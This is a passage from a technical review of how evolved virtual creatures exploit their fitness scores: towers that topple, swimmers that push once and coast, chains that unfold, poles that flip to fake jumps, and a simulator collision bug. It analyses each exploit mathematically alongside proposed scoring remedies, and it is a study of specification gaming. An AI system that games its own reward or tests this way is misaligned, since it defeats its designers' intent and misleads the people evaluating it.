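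A caption in Framsticks' *First videos* describes a creature "pushed up from under-surface position." The caption adds that a neural network controls the creature's movements, but that the network's influence is not visible in the video. The visible movement therefore probably came from the starting position.

Few launches have been documented, and evolution didn't select the exploding creatures or the one in the video for their launches. Sims removed overlapping bodies from the outset, as did Miconi and Channon, so their results can't show how often evolution would have exploited the overlap.

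### Bodies that start in the air

A program can avoid overlap with the ground by releasing each body slightly above it, but the body then gains speed as it falls. If its lowest point starts at height e, it lands at a speed of √(2ge). In the trials of Qiu and colleagues, bodies started 15 to 25 cm above the floor, so they would have landed at 1.7 to 2.2 m/s.

This speed is vertical, but a slanted limb or a leaning body can turn some of it into forward movement when it hits a floor with friction. The effect matters most for small bodies. A 20 cm drop adds only 4 percent to the potential energy of an upright 10 m rod, but it adds four times the resting potential energy of a flat robot whose center of mass is 5 cm above its underside.

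A drop affects a height score more directly. One of Sims's measures for jumping was the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached. If scoring starts while the body is still in the air, every creature scores at least the height at which its lowest part started. If that height is 50 cm, a creature that lands and then jumps 30 cm gets the same score as one that drops and lies still, so selection can't favor the first weak jumpers.

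The problem is worse if the program places each body by its center. If the center is 1 m above the ground, the underside of a cube 1 m wide is at 50 cm, while that of a cube 20 cm wide is at 90 cm. Evolution can then raise the score by making bodies smaller, without producing any that jump.

Sims's alternative measure, the average height of the lowest part over the whole trial, reduces this error. A body that drops from height e and stays on the ground has an average of

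(2/3) · e · √(2e/g) / T

over an evaluation window of length T. A 1 m drop then contributes only 3 cm to the average over 10 seconds. A creature that makes one 30 cm hop after another would average 20 cm and easily win.

If the program starts scoring when the body first touches the ground, it excludes the initial height but still counts the bounce. A body that rebounds at half its landing speed rises to a quarter of the height it fell from, so a 1 m drop still produces a 25 cm "jump." The program has to wait until the body comes to rest before it starts scoring. Sims did not describe how his program positioned jumpers at the start, and he reported no creature that scored from a drop.

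### How later programs start a trial

Miconi and Channon ran each trial for 10,000 time steps, or 100 seconds, but started measuring distance only after the first 12.5 seconds. They wanted to penalize creatures that fell over and used their "sheer length" to get a good score.

The joint motors were on from the start, so this is not a settling period, but 12.5 seconds is long enough to exclude almost any ordinary fall. A 10 m rod leaning by only a ten-thousandth of a degree would land in that time. A block that stands securely could still tip itself over later, but it would need a controller that could delay the movement, and Miconi and Channon did not give their creatures ready-made timers or oscillators.

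Ignoring the first 12.5 seconds probably mattered most early in an evolutionary run. Miconi and Channon's first creatures could not walk. Their joints turned until they reached their limits, and then the creatures stopped, so a single fall could have beaten all of them if it had counted. Even a slow walker can beat a fall, because a 5 m fall averages only 0.05 m/s over 100 seconds.

Of Miconi and Channon's 15 runs, only one failed to produce any effective locomotion, and another still performed poorly at the end. The successful creatures crawled, undulated like snakes or bounced. These results are encouraging for the procedure, but Miconi and Channon did not report a comparison with runs that counted the whole trial.

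Růžička (2014), in *Virtual Creatures simulated in Framsticks*, used different procedures for two goals. In the first experiment, he wanted creatures to grow as tall as possible. Each simulation started only after the body had stabilized, so creatures that fell over received low scores. He did not say how long this stabilization phase lasted.

Most of the resulting creatures balanced on one leg, with many parts clustered at the top. This shape scored well because Framsticks calculated height as a weighted average over the whole body. Růžička wanted tall creatures, so standing upright was not a loophole here. But his results show that evolution can produce towers that stay standing through a stabilization phase, although his had no motors that could have tipped them over afterwards.

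In his other experiment, Růžička evolved creatures to travel as far as possible from their starting point. He set their lifetime to 1,000 in Framsticks' units and measured distance at about 950. He chose this long lifetime because, with a much shorter one, creatures that "only initially fling themselves and then remain still" would score well. He did not say that such creatures had evolved.

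## Swimmers that push once and bodies that unfold

Růžička guarded against creatures that fling themselves once and then lie still. Taylor and Massey had seen much the same behavior in water more than a decade earlier. Many of their runs produced swimmers that pushed off from the starting position, coasted and soon stopped. In some runs, creatures folded up and then stretched out in one direction, which also moved their center of mass.

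### Taylor and Massey's swimmers

Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system while working at MathEngine, a physics software company, and published the results in 2001. Their creatures were made of cylinders with rounded ends, and the maximum number of parts was usually set between 4 and 10. A typical run with 300 creatures took four to eight hours on one PC. The simplest score was the distance a creature's center of mass moved.

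In water, this score tended to select creatures that made a single thrust. They outscored most of the random creatures in the first generations, so they reproduced. Repeating the thrust would have taken them farther, but in many populations repeated thrusting seemed hard to evolve from a single thrust.

Taylor and Massey did not count how often single-thrust swimmers won. They looked at many runs after a few generations and continued only those with interesting or unusual creatures, so we can't estimate the frequency from the swimmers they published, many of which were snake-like.

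A single thrust is easy to produce because it needs no rhythm. In Taylor and Massey's system, the controller set a target angle for each joint, so a constant signal made the joint swing to that angle once and stay there. Sims's controllers set forces instead, but a constant signal had a similar effect because it turned the joint until the joint reached its limit. If the moving limb pushed against the water, the creature got one stroke.

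### How far one push carries a swimmer

Suppose a single stroke gives a swimmer a speed of v₀, after which its joints stay still and only drag acts on it. If drag is proportional to speed, the speed v falls at the rate

dv/dt = −kv, which gives v = v₀ · e^(−kt).

Here k measures how strongly the water slows the swimmer. Adding up the speed over an evaluation window of length T gives

distance = (v₀/k) · (1 − e^(−kT)).

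With v₀ = 1 m/s, k = 0.5 per second and T = 10 s, the swimmer coasts 1.99 m. A paddler that swims at a steady 0.15 m/s covers 1.5 m. In the last two seconds, the coasting swimmer averages about 0.012 m/s, less than a tenth of the paddler's speed. It can never go farther than v₀/k, or 2 m, so the paddler overtakes it after about 13 seconds.

If drag is proportional to the square of speed, then

dv/dt = −cv², and distance = (1/c) · ln(1 + c · v₀ · T).

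This kind of drag weakens faster as the swimmer slows down, so the swimmer coasts much farther. With c = 0.5 per meter, the drag at 1 m/s is the same as in the first example, but the results are very different:

| Swimmer | Distance in 10 s | Mean speed in the last 2 of those 10 s | Distance in 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaster, drag proportional to speed | 1.99 m | 0.012 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Coaster, drag proportional to speed squared | 3.58 m | 0.18 m/s | 6.5 m |
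| Steady paddler | 1.5 m | 0.15 m/s | 7.5 m |

If drag grows with the square of speed, the paddler needs about 41 seconds to overtake the coaster. Taylor and Massey's windows ranged from 10 to 50 seconds, and most of that range would be too short for the paddler to get ahead.

Sims's simulated water resisted each surface in proportion to its speed, while Taylor and Massey's drag grew with the square of speed. Their formula also counted only the part of a cylinder's velocity that was perpendicular to its long axis. Under this formula, a straight body gliding lengthwise would have no drag and would coast forever. Their single-thrust swimmers soon stopped, though, presumably because some of their parts lay across the direction of travel.

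Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, also used squared drag when they evolved soft-bodied swimmers. They noted that their formula left out the forces from accelerating the surrounding water and the vortices that a moving body sheds, and they limited their conclusions to the simulation. Real swimmers coast too, so coasting itself is not a simulator bug, but how far a creature coasts depends heavily on how the experimenter models water.

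### Why the second stroke is hard to reach

A single mutation that replaces a coaster's constant signal with an oscillating one may not turn it into a swimmer. A joint has to swing back before it can push again, and the return swing pushes the creature the wrong way.

For example, suppose drag is proportional to speed, as in the first calculation, and the creature makes one stroke per second. Each forward stroke adds 1 m/s to its velocity and each return stroke subtracts 1 m/s. After 10 seconds, this creature is 0.75 m from its starting point, compared with 1.99 m for the coaster. If another mutation halves the effect of the return stroke, perhaps by letting a flipper fold on the way back, the distance rises to 4.8 m. To beat the coaster, the return stroke has to be about 15 percent weaker than the forward stroke. An oscillating creature without this second improvement scores worse than its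 parent and probably dies out, so the single thrust is a local optimum. Cases like this support the remark by Lehman and colleagues that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended outcome.

Taylor and Massey's selection method would have made coasting harder to escape, because it passed the best fifth of each generation unchanged into the next. A successful coaster stayed in the population until enough creatures beat it. They suggested keeping the population more varied by splitting it into groups that interbreed only occasionally, but they had not run enough experiments to say whether this worked.

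Another way to keep a population varied is to replace every member each generation. Kvalsund, Glette and Veenstra did this in *Centralized and Decentralized Control in Modular Robots and Their Effect on Morphology* (2022) because it can sometimes dislodge a population that has settled on one solution too early.

*Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) measured the loss in performance from this method. The robots had 30 seconds to travel as far forward as possible over rough ground. Replacing all 200 robots in each generation produced more varied populations than keeping the best 200 among the parents and offspring. When each new robot also had 30 attempts to tune its controller, the best score after 166 generations was modestly lower with full replacement, at 11.8 compared with 12.8 when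 the best robots survived. The experiment did not test whether the extra variety helps a population escape from a trick such as the single thrust.

### Giving late movement more weight

Sims anticipated the problem in 1994. He scored swimmers by their speed but gave more weight to their velocities in the final phase of the test, so that continued movement would beat a single initial push. He did not say how long this phase lasted or how much extra weight it received.

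A simple version of late weighting divides a 10-second window into its first 8 seconds and its last 2. If a creature covers d₁ in the first part and d₂ in the second, and late movement has weight w, then

score = (d₁ + w · d₂) / (8 + 2w).

If drag is proportional to speed, the coaster covers 1.96 m in the first part and 0.02 m in the second, while the paddler covers 1.2 m and 0.3 m. The paddler scores higher if w, the weight on the second part, is greater than about 2.8. With w = 5, the paddler scores 0.15 m/s and the coaster 0.12 m/s.

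Late weighting also makes repeated strokes easier to evolve. If only the last two seconds counted, an oscillating creature would need a return stroke only 1 percent weaker than its forward stroke to beat the coaster, rather than 15 percent weaker. It would still lose if the two strokes were equally strong.

Late weighting seemed to Taylor and Massey to have worked for Sims. It helped somewhat in their own runs, but populations still got stuck fairly often after single-thrust creatures had won the early generations.

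One likely reason is that late weighting can favor a steady swimmer only if the population contains one. If the other creatures hardly move, a coaster still drifting at 0.012 m/s wins whatever the weight. The drag formula may also have contributed. In the example with squared drag, the coaster is still faster than the paddler in the last two seconds, so no weight would let the paddler win. But this explanation is less convincing than the lack of good swimmers, because Taylor and Massey's coasters soon stopped.

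Late weighting could also reward creatures that wait. If a creature makes its only push after 8 seconds, it coasts 1.26 m before the window ends. With w = 5, it scores 0.35 m/s, more than twice the paddler's score. Its controller would need a way to delay the stroke, such as a slow oscillator. Neither Sims nor Taylor and Massey reported such a creature.

### Rewarding a straight course

Sims also measured the greatest distance the center of mass reached from its starting point during the test, to favor creatures that swam straight over those that swam in circles. A creature that swims at 0.3 m/s around a circle 1.5 m in circumference has a path length of 3 m after 10 seconds, but it is never more than about 0.5 m from the start. The steady paddler gets 1.5 m by either measure.

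This doesn't penalize coasting, because the coasting creature travels in a straight line and gets full credit for its 1.99 m. It could even reward a creature that lunges forward and then drifts back, since the program keeps the creature's greatest distance.

A more recent measure that rewards a straight course has the same limitation. In *EvoRobogami* (2022), people helped design walking robots, and the program scored each robot after 30 seconds by its forward displacement minus half its sideways displacement. A robot that ends up 2 m away at 45 degrees to the forward direction scores only about 0.7 m, but one that lunges 2 m straight ahead and then lies still scores the full 2 m.

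### Longer tests and built-in rhythms

Taylor and Massey thought a longer test might in some cases have put more pressure on creatures to repeat their thrust. The formulas support this, since the steady paddler eventually overtakes the coaster under either kind of drag. But in a 50-second test, a swimmer that paddles for 50 seconds and then stops gets the same score as one that would have continued for an hour.

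Ending a test when a creature stops moving saves time, but it does not remove the reward for a single push. Kvalsund and colleagues scored their robots by net displacement over about 20 seconds. They first left each robot for 2 seconds with its controller off, because otherwise robots often scored by somersaulting or falling over. The program ended a test early if the robot had not moved for 2 seconds. A robot that lunged once after the settling period and then lay still would have had a shorter test but kept the distance it had gained.

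Another approach is to make rhythmic movement likely from the start. Taylor and Massey could raise the probability that their random controllers contained wave generators. Later systems often build the rhythm in. De Bruin and colleagues drove every joint with a sine wave, and Corucci and colleagues made the active blocks of their soft robots expand and contract in the same way. As long as the waves are large enough to matter, such a robot cannot make one stroke and then hold still.

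Miconi and Channon objected to ready-made oscillators because they supply part of the solution in advance. In their own runs without them, scores stayed low until an oscillating mechanism first appeared, then rose quickly. They also judged by eye that Taylor and Massey's creatures did not compare well with their own or with Sims's, though they admitted the judgment was partly subjective. If they were right, ready-made oscillators were not enough to produce good movers.

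A built-in rhythm also affects the choice of measurement window. Corucci and colleagues tested each robot for a fixed number of cycles rather than a fixed time, and evolution could change the length of a cycle. Ten cycles last 5 seconds at two cycles per second, but 20 seconds at one cycle every two seconds. Since the score was distance, this favored robots that traveled far per cycle, even if they were slow.

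### Bodies that unfold

In some of Taylor and Massey's runs, creatures started the test compactly folded and then unfolded in one direction. This moved their center of mass, which raised their score. As with the single thrust, populations that developed this trick early sometimes had trouble evolving continuous movements that would have scored higher.

The simplest model is a uniform chain of length L with one end anchored in place. At the start, the chain is folded up so tightly that all of it is close to the anchor. When it has stretched out in a straight line, its parts are spread evenly between 0 and L, so

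- the center of mass has moved about L/2,
- the far tip has moved about L,
- the anchored part has not moved.

A toppling rod also gains half its length. If the chain is 4 m long, its center of mass moves 2 m, which is more than the steady paddler's 1.5 m in a 10-second test. A real chain can't fold to zero length. Eight half-meter links folded in a zigzag still take up half a meter, so the center of mass moves only 1.75 m.

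The anchor is necessary because a body can't move its own center of mass without a force from outside. If a chain floats freely without resistance, its two halves move apart as it unfolds and its center of mass stays where it was. Friction can hold one end in place on land, and drag can do the same in water, though less well. Taylor and Massey's drag formula would have helped, since a cylinder lying across the direction of movement resists being pushed backward while the others slide forward lengthwise with almost no resistance. They did not say whether their unfolding creatures were swimmers or crawlers.

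A settling period does not reliably stop creatures from scoring by unfolding. Without gravity, as in Sims's water, a folded body can stay folded while its motors are off. On land, a limp body may partly unfold before scoring begins, but gravity won't open one that lies on the ground in a flat zigzag.

Late weighting works poorly too. If the 4 m chain unfolds steadily over the whole 10 seconds, its center of mass moves at 0.2 m/s throughout, so it is still faster than the paddler in the last two seconds. A longer window is more effective, because the chain's center of mass can't move more than 2 m and the paddler overtakes it after about 13 seconds. But an 8 m chain would stay ahead for almost 27 seconds.

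For robots with a built-in rhythm, another remedy is to measure movement over complete cycles only. *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) describes robots that settled for 9.42 seconds with their motors off and then moved until the 60-second mark, which gave them eight full cycles. The settling period was meant to stop the robots from gaining by bouncing when they dropped to the ground. Using complete cycles also means that each joint ends at about the same point in its cycle as it began, so a body that stretches out during the cycle has folded up again by the time the program measures its final position. This doesn't work if evolution can give the joints unrelated rhythms, or if a joint can move once and stay there.

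### Choosing the tracked point

Taylor and Massey used the center of mass in most runs, but they also experimented with other ways of measuring distance. One was to score a creature by the body part that had moved least. If pᵢ is the horizontal position of part i, then

score = the smallest value of ‖pᵢ(T) − pᵢ(0)‖ among all the parts.

The score then stays at zero if any part is anchored, however far the rest of the body stretches. Taylor and Massey did not report how well this worked, but geometry shows which tricks it should exclude. In each case below, the body is 4 m long and made of many short parts.

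| Movement | Center of mass | Rear or bottom part | Front or top part | Least-moved part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chain unfolds from an anchored rear end | 2 m | 0 m | 4 m | 0 m |
| A tower topples around a planted base | 2 m | 0 m | 4 m | 0 m |
| A body slides forward after one push | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| A tower somersaults over its top and lands flat | 6 m | 8 m | 4 m | 4 m |

Scoring a creature by the part that moved least removes the reward for unfolding and for falling over while the base stays in place. It would not have stopped the single-thrust swimmers, because every part of a sliding body moves the same distance.

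It only partly discounts the somersault. The top of the tower lands 4 m ahead, and then the rest of the body swings over it until the base lies 8 m ahead, so even the part that moves least has moved 4 m. A rigid tower could not do this with the energy of its fall alone, because it would lose some when it hit the ground and have too little left to stand upright again. The creature would need motors or a body that could curl up and roll.

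The measure also works less well for creatures with few parts. If a tower is a single rigid block, that block is also its least-moved part, so a 4 m tower still gains 2 m by toppling if the program tracks the block's middle. In a tower of n equal stacked blocks, the middle of the lowest block moves h/(2n), where h is the height of the tower. A 4 m tower therefore gains 1 m with two blocks and 25 cm with eight. Selection would favor towers made of a few long blocks.

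A later program uses a similar measure but compares all parts with a single starting point. The example code in *Writing a Robogen Scenario*, teaching material from the Swiss university EPFL, scores a robot by how far its closest body part ends up from the robot's start position. It then takes the lowest score from several trials, so one lucky trial is not enough for a high score.

An anchored chain scores almost nothing by this measure, but a long body that does travel also loses credit. Suppose a 2 m snake begins with its head at the start position and crawls forward 2 m. Its tail is now at the start position, so the snake scores zero. Taylor and Massey's version would give it 2 m, because it compares each part's position with where that part started.

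### Tracking the root part

Many programs build a creature outward from one root part, and that part is another convenient point to track. Chaumont and Adami let a creature absorb food when the center of its root block came within 2 m of it. In the modular robots of *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), the root is a large brick that holds the controller board and the battery.

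Every creature has a root that is easy to find, but tracking it helps only if it is in the right place. Unfolding the 4 m chain scores zero if the root is at the anchored end, but 4 m if it is at the far end, which is twice the score from tracking the center of mass. Evolution can often produce either arrangement by changing where the other parts attach.

The root can also move without a push from outside. When a free-floating 4 m chain unfolds symmetrically, its center of mass stays still, but a root at one end moves 2 m. A heavy root reduces this effect. If the root has nine tenths of the body's mass and pushes the rest 4 m away from itself, it moves only 40 cm in the other direction. It is therefore safer to track the center of mass of a body that floats freely and the least-moved part of one that can anchor itself.

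One example score in Framsticks competition code still uses the simpler measure, the distance between a creature's center of gravity at birth and at death. This is a reasonable starting point when bodies are small compared with the distances they travel. The robots of Kvalsund and colleagues were made of modules about 8 cm high, with an average of six modules per robot in a random population. A straight chain of six could gain only about 24 cm by unfolding from one end, while a robot that scored 30 in their units had traveled 2.4 m.

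### The cost of a more detailed score

An experimenter could combine these measures, for example by using the least-moved part, complete cycles and extra weight for late movement, but each addition requires new choices. *Emergent Morphology*, an account of experiments with animated creatures, describes populations that moved better by swinging their heads wildly to shift the center of mass or by using their heads as feet. The experiments included separate scores for how the creatures treated their heads, but these were difficult to balance with the locomotion score. The right balance depended on how the body could move, how long the test lasted and how the program modeled physics.

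Making fitness functions ever more specific worked against Taylor and Massey's aim of automatic design. But simple fitness functions sometimes produced the movements they wanted, and they considered their goal at least partly achieved.

A more complicated fitness function can also make it harder for evolution to begin. Taylor pointed out in *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters* that at least one creature in the random first generation must score above zero. This becomes less likely as the function's requirements increase. A function that rewarded only sustained, straight movement by every part of the body might reject all the coasters and unfolding chains, but it might also reject every other creature in the first generation, leaving none to breed.

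The alternatives Taylor discussed included contests between creatures, as in Sims's fight for the cube, and selection by a human viewer. The biologist Tom Ray had already tried selecting creatures himself, choosing parents by how much he liked their appearance and movement. A person watching the screen would easily notice that a swimmer had stopped. But Ray was not looking for realistic movement, and he deliberately bred some creatures whose parts flew apart and came back together because the physics software could not keep their joints in place.

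## Jumpers that stood tall or turned upside down

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. He tried two ways of scoring them, one after the other, and both gave high scores to some creatures that never jumped. He discovered this only when he watched them. Lehman and colleagues give a first-hand account, as Krčah was a co-author.

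### Krčah's two scores

Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached during the test. The runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally, though, they produced a tall tower that earned a high score without moving, because its center of gravity was high from the start.

To close this loophole, Krčah instead measured the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower should gain nothing, because its bottom block stays on the floor.

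The new scores seemed to show a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping, but only because some extremely tall creatures were somersaulting, as was clear on screen. Each had a few large blocks that formed a kind of head on top of a long, thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As it fell, the foot, which was the block used to score the jump, swung up into the air.

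The size of the improvement was itself suspicious. A jump ten times as high takes ten times as much energy per kilogram of body. Under Sims's rule for joint strength, a creature twice as large in every dimension could put eight times as much energy into a jump, but it would also weigh eight times as much, so it would jump no higher. Krčah's simulator may have limited strength differently, but a tall body that suddenly jumps ten times as high is worth checking in any simulator.

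The account does not give the height of the pole, the length of the test or the number of runs. If "tenfold" refers to the earlier 7 cm jumps, the best score was a little under 70 cm. A pole that turns upside down raises its foot by its full height, so these creatures were probably around 70 cm tall, almost five times as tall as the jumpers.

### Three ways to measure a jump

Krčah's second score is similar to, but not the same as, Sims's score for jumping, which is the greatest height of the creature's lowest part. In the formulas below, z(t) is the height of the center of mass at time t, zᵢ(t) is the height of block i's lowest point above the ground, and b is the block that is lowest at the start.

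- Center-of-mass score (Krčah's first) = max over t of z(t)
- Starting-block score (Krčah's second) = max over t of z_b(t)
- Lowest-part score (Sims) = max over t of [min over i of zᵢ(t)]

Krčah's second score tracks the same block throughout the test, while Sims's tracks whichever part is lowest at each moment.

To compare the three scores, suppose the tower is a uniform column 70 cm tall. The pole is also 70 cm tall, but nearly all its weight is in a small head at the top. It can turn over in two ways. In the slow version, it tips until its head lies on the floor, then a joint swings the light pole up over the head. In the fast version, it kicks its foot away so hard that the whole body is briefly in the air. The hopper is 15 cm tall, with its center of mass in the middle, and keeps its posture as it rises 7 cm.

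| Creature | Center-of-mass score | Starting-block score | Lowest-part score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless tower, 70 cm | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole that turns over slowly, 70 cm | 70 cm | 70 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole that kicks itself into the air, 70 cm | 70 cm | 82 cm | 52.5 cm |
| Hopper, 15 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |

Under the center-of-mass score, a uniform tower needs to be only 29 cm tall to tie with the hopper, and a top-heavy one can be shorter, so it is surprising that towers won only occasionally. Perhaps the search usually found small hoppers first and then improved them, or tall bodies tended to fall over, but the account includes no explanation.

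### Why the choice of block mattered

The starting-block score seems reasonable for a creature that stays upright, because its feet leave the ground last. If they are 7 cm up, the rest of its body is at least that high. But if the creature turns over, its feet can be high in the air while its head rests on the floor.

The lowest part of a body is never higher than block b or the center of mass, so a creature's lowest-part score can't exceed either of its other two scores. For the hopper, block b remains the lowest part throughout, so the starting-block score and Sims's score are equal. For the slow pole, they differ by the full 70 cm.

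The starting-block score also directly rewarded longer poles, since each additional 10 cm of pole added about 10 cm to the score. Turning over took little energy because the head was heavy and only the light pole had to rise. Unlike a uniform tower that somersaults, a head-heavy pole ends with most of its weight on the floor. If the pole makes up 5 percent of the creature's weight, the center of mass drops from about 68 cm to about 2 cm as the body turns over.

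A settling period would not have fixed this score. The pole would fall over before the test began, but the creature could then lie on the floor and raise the pole with a joint. A creature lying on its back could likewise raise one leg. Either method would work as long as the raised part was the one the program picked at the start.

The score also depends on how the program measures a block's height. The account refers to the distance between the ground and the block, and later to the creature's "lowest point." If the whole pole is one long block and the program measures from the ground to the nearest part of it, a creature standing on its head scores only the height of its head, because the nearest part is where the pole joins the head. A nearly tenfold gain suggests that the program followed a point near the foot, or that the foot was a separate block. If the program had followed the middle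 of each block, a motionless tower made of a single 70 cm block would again have scored 35 cm.

### What Sims's score still pays for

The slow pole scores nothing on Sims's measure because some part of it is always on the ground. The fast pole also scores nothing for its final upside-down pose, because its head is then on the ground. But for a fraction of a second before that, no part of the fast pole touches the ground.

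Once the foot is in the air, nothing holds up the head, which falls 70 cm in 0.38 seconds. To turn the pole half a circle in that time, the kick must give the foot a speed of about 5.8 m/s. A falling object covers a quarter of its distance in the first half of the time, so after 0.19 seconds the head is still 52.5 cm above the floor. The pole is then horizontal, so every part of the creature is at least 52.5 cm up, although its center of mass has been falling since the start.

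A gentler kick gives a lower score. If the foot starts at 4 m/s, the lowest part reaches about 33 cm. Below about 2.6 m/s (√(gL) for a pole of length L = 0.7 m), the foot never leaves the floor.

The fast kick takes little energy. A thin pole of mass m that turns about one end, with its other end moving at speed v, has kinetic energy mv²/6. If the pole is 5 percent of the creature's weight, the kick takes about 0.28 joules per kilogram of the whole body, compared with 0.69 for a real 7 cm hop. A creature could therefore score much higher on Sims's formula by pulling up a long, light leg than by jumping.

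This calculation treats the head as a point and ignores the effort needed to keep it from spinning the other way. A real kick would be harder to produce, and a large head would reach the floor sooner. Sims reported a number of simple jumping creatures, of fewer kinds than his swimmers and walkers, and did not mention any that cleared the ground this way. The behavior is a loophole only if "jumping" means throwing the body's weight upward. Animals also pull up their legs when they jump over an obstacle, so an experimenter who wants creatures to clear a fence might welcome it.

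Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's jumpers cheated by exploiting an error in the simulator's collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's own body parts touched in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air. None of the three formulas could have excluded this, because the whole body did rise within the simulation. Sims had to correct the simulator, and his creatures then evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

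### Subtracting the starting height

A simple change to Krčah's first score would have dealt with both the tower and the pole. The program could record the height of the center of mass at the start and subtract it from the greatest height:

rise = max over t of z(t) − z(0).

The tower's center of mass does not move, and the pole's only falls, so both score zero. The hopper scores 7 cm. The same subtraction barely changes the starting-block score, because the lowest block normally starts on the floor.

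A creature can now score by starting low and standing up. If a uniform chain 70 cm long starts folded flat on the floor and then stretches upward, its center of mass rises by about 35 cm while its lower end stays on the ground. This is the same trick as unfolding in water, but vertical instead of horizontal. A settling period makes it more likely because it leaves bodies collapsed on the floor, from which they can stand up.

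A stricter version would start measuring when the last part of the body leaves the ground. From then until some part touches down, gravity is the only outside force if the simulator ignores air resistance. The creature can fold, stretch or somersault, but none of this changes the path of its center of mass. Its remaining rise depends only on its upward speed v at takeoff:

rise after takeoff = v² / (2g).

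The tower, both versions of the pole and the unfolding chain score zero by this measure until they bounce. A tall body that drops 70 cm and rebounds at a third of its landing speed rises about 8 cm, which is more than the hopper's 7 cm. So the program would still need to deal with the potential energy of a tall starting pose, either by letting the body settle or by making the floor less springy. A block that stands securely on its end could stay upright through the settling period and then tip itself over, as in the walking test.

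### Averaging the height of the lowest part

Sims's alternative, the average height of the lowest part, reduces the reward for a single moment in the air, as it does for a drop at the start. The fast pole is off the ground for 0.38 seconds, so its average over a 10-second test is about 0.9 cm.

Averaging also lowers the scores of genuine jumpers that jump only once. A single 7 cm hop lasts 0.24 seconds and adds only about 0.1 cm to the average, so the fast pole still scores higher. The hopper has to hop nine times in 10 seconds to beat it. If it hops without a pause, it averages 4.7 cm. The pole cannot match this by repeating its trick, because it would first have to lift its heavy head back to the top.

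| Creature | Rise of center of mass from start | Rise after takeoff | Average height of lowest part over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless tower | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole that kicks itself into the air | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Folded 70 cm chain that stands up | 35 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| One 7 cm hop | 7 cm | 7 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Nonstop 7 cm hops | 7 cm | 7 cm | 4.7 cm |
| One 80 cm leap | 80 cm | 80 cm | 4.3 cm |

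In the last two rows, averaging gives a creature that makes tiny hops throughout the test a higher score than one that leaps 80 cm and then rests. Krčah wanted creatures to jump as high above the ground as possible, so this ranking is wrong for that purpose, though it may suit an experimenter who wants lively bouncing.

Lengthening the fast pole could also raise its average, because the fall would be higher and last longer. The average grows with the pole's length to the power of 1.5, so a pole four times as long scores eight times as much. At 2.8 m, it would average about 7.4 cm and beat the nonstop hopper. However, the kick would have to be twice as fast, and a long, thin pole is hard to swing without a strong joint.

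### When weak jumpers score nothing

A strict jumping score makes early progress harder. The player nomimi (2017) complained in *what is "the best of the gen"*, a forum thread about the game *Evolution*, that the program sometimes chose a motionless creature as the best jumper even though many others jumped. Nomimi suspected that the game rewarded the highest center of gravity and asked the developer to use the height of the lowest joint instead.

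The developer replied that the game already did this. A creature's score was the greatest height its lowest joint reached above the ground, so a creature that stood still and one that stretched upward without leaving the ground both scored 0. The developer thought the stretching creature should score higher than the still one because it was closer to jumping. The reply does not explain how a motionless creature could have beaten real jumpers. The game may have released creatures slightly above the ground or had some other fault.

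As a remedy, the developer considered a weighted average of the heights of the lowest and highest joints. This would help distinguish a stretching creature from a motionless one, but it would also reward tallness again. If both joints count equally, the 15 cm hopper scores (7 + 22)/2, or 14.5 cm. A motionless 29 cm tower also scores 14.5 cm, as it did under Krčah's first score. If the lowest joint counts for nine tenths, the hopper scores 8.5 cm and the tower has to be 85 cm tall to match it.

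The bonus is riskier when bodies can evolve. If all the competitors have the same body, none of them can gain by growing, and the bonus mainly rewards stretching. With evolving bodies, it would be safer to reward only how far the highest joint rises above its starting position, and to cap that reward at, say, 1 cm. A stretching creature would then outscore a motionless one, but not one that jumps well.

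The developer promised to try the idea for the next update. The thread ends there, so it does not show whether the weighted average produced better jumpers or taller ones.

### How a false jump can pass for progress

Much of Krčah's work compared search methods by their scores, and his flipping poles would have been easy to miss in research of that kind. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) introduced a method for evolving bodies and neural controllers together, based on an existing algorithm called NEAT. The method needed significantly fewer fitness evaluations than a standard genetic algorithm on all four fitness functions tested.

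Counting evaluations is a fair way to compare the speed of two searches, but it assumes that the fitness function measures the intended behavior. If one of the functions had rewarded flipping, a method that discovered flipping poles sooner would have looked more efficient. There is no sign that this affected Krčah's comparison, and the paper's abstract does not mention jumping. Still, a faster rise in score is weak evidence of jumping until someone has looked at what the creatures do.

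His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), describes the method as Hierarchical NEAT. One of its main components protects new designs by dividing the population into species, so that creatures compete mostly with others like themselves. A clumsy hopper could then survive for a while beside a tall tower that outscored it, which might give it time to improve. But a 70 cm pole would still rank above a 7 cm hopper under the starting-block score.

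Krčah (2016) later showed, in *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots*, that for certain problems a search can avoid getting stuck in local optima if it ignores the original goal and rewards any new behavior instead. This more radical approach is called novelty search. For jumpers, it would remove the pressure to make poles ever longer, and a population might contain hoppers, towers and somersaulting poles at the same time. But the experimenter would still have to decide which was the best jumper, and by the starting-block score that would again be the pole.

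## Two-legged walkers that lunge and fall

Sims's towers and Krčah's poles scored well because evolution could make them taller. Falling can also score well when the body is fixed and only its controller evolves. A two-legged walker starts each trial upright, with much of its weight about a leg's length above the ground, and it falls unless its controller keeps it balanced. Falling forward moves its center of mass forward, and early in an evolutionary run this can take it farther than any competitor can walk.

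### Why a dive beats a first step

Let c be the height of a biped's center of mass when it stands, s the length of its steps and n the number of steps it takes before it falls. Suppose the trial ends as soon as the center of mass sinks to half its standing height. A stiff biped that topples over its leading foot has turned 60 degrees by then, because cos 60° = ½. Its center of mass is c · sin 60°, or 0.87c, in front of that foot, so

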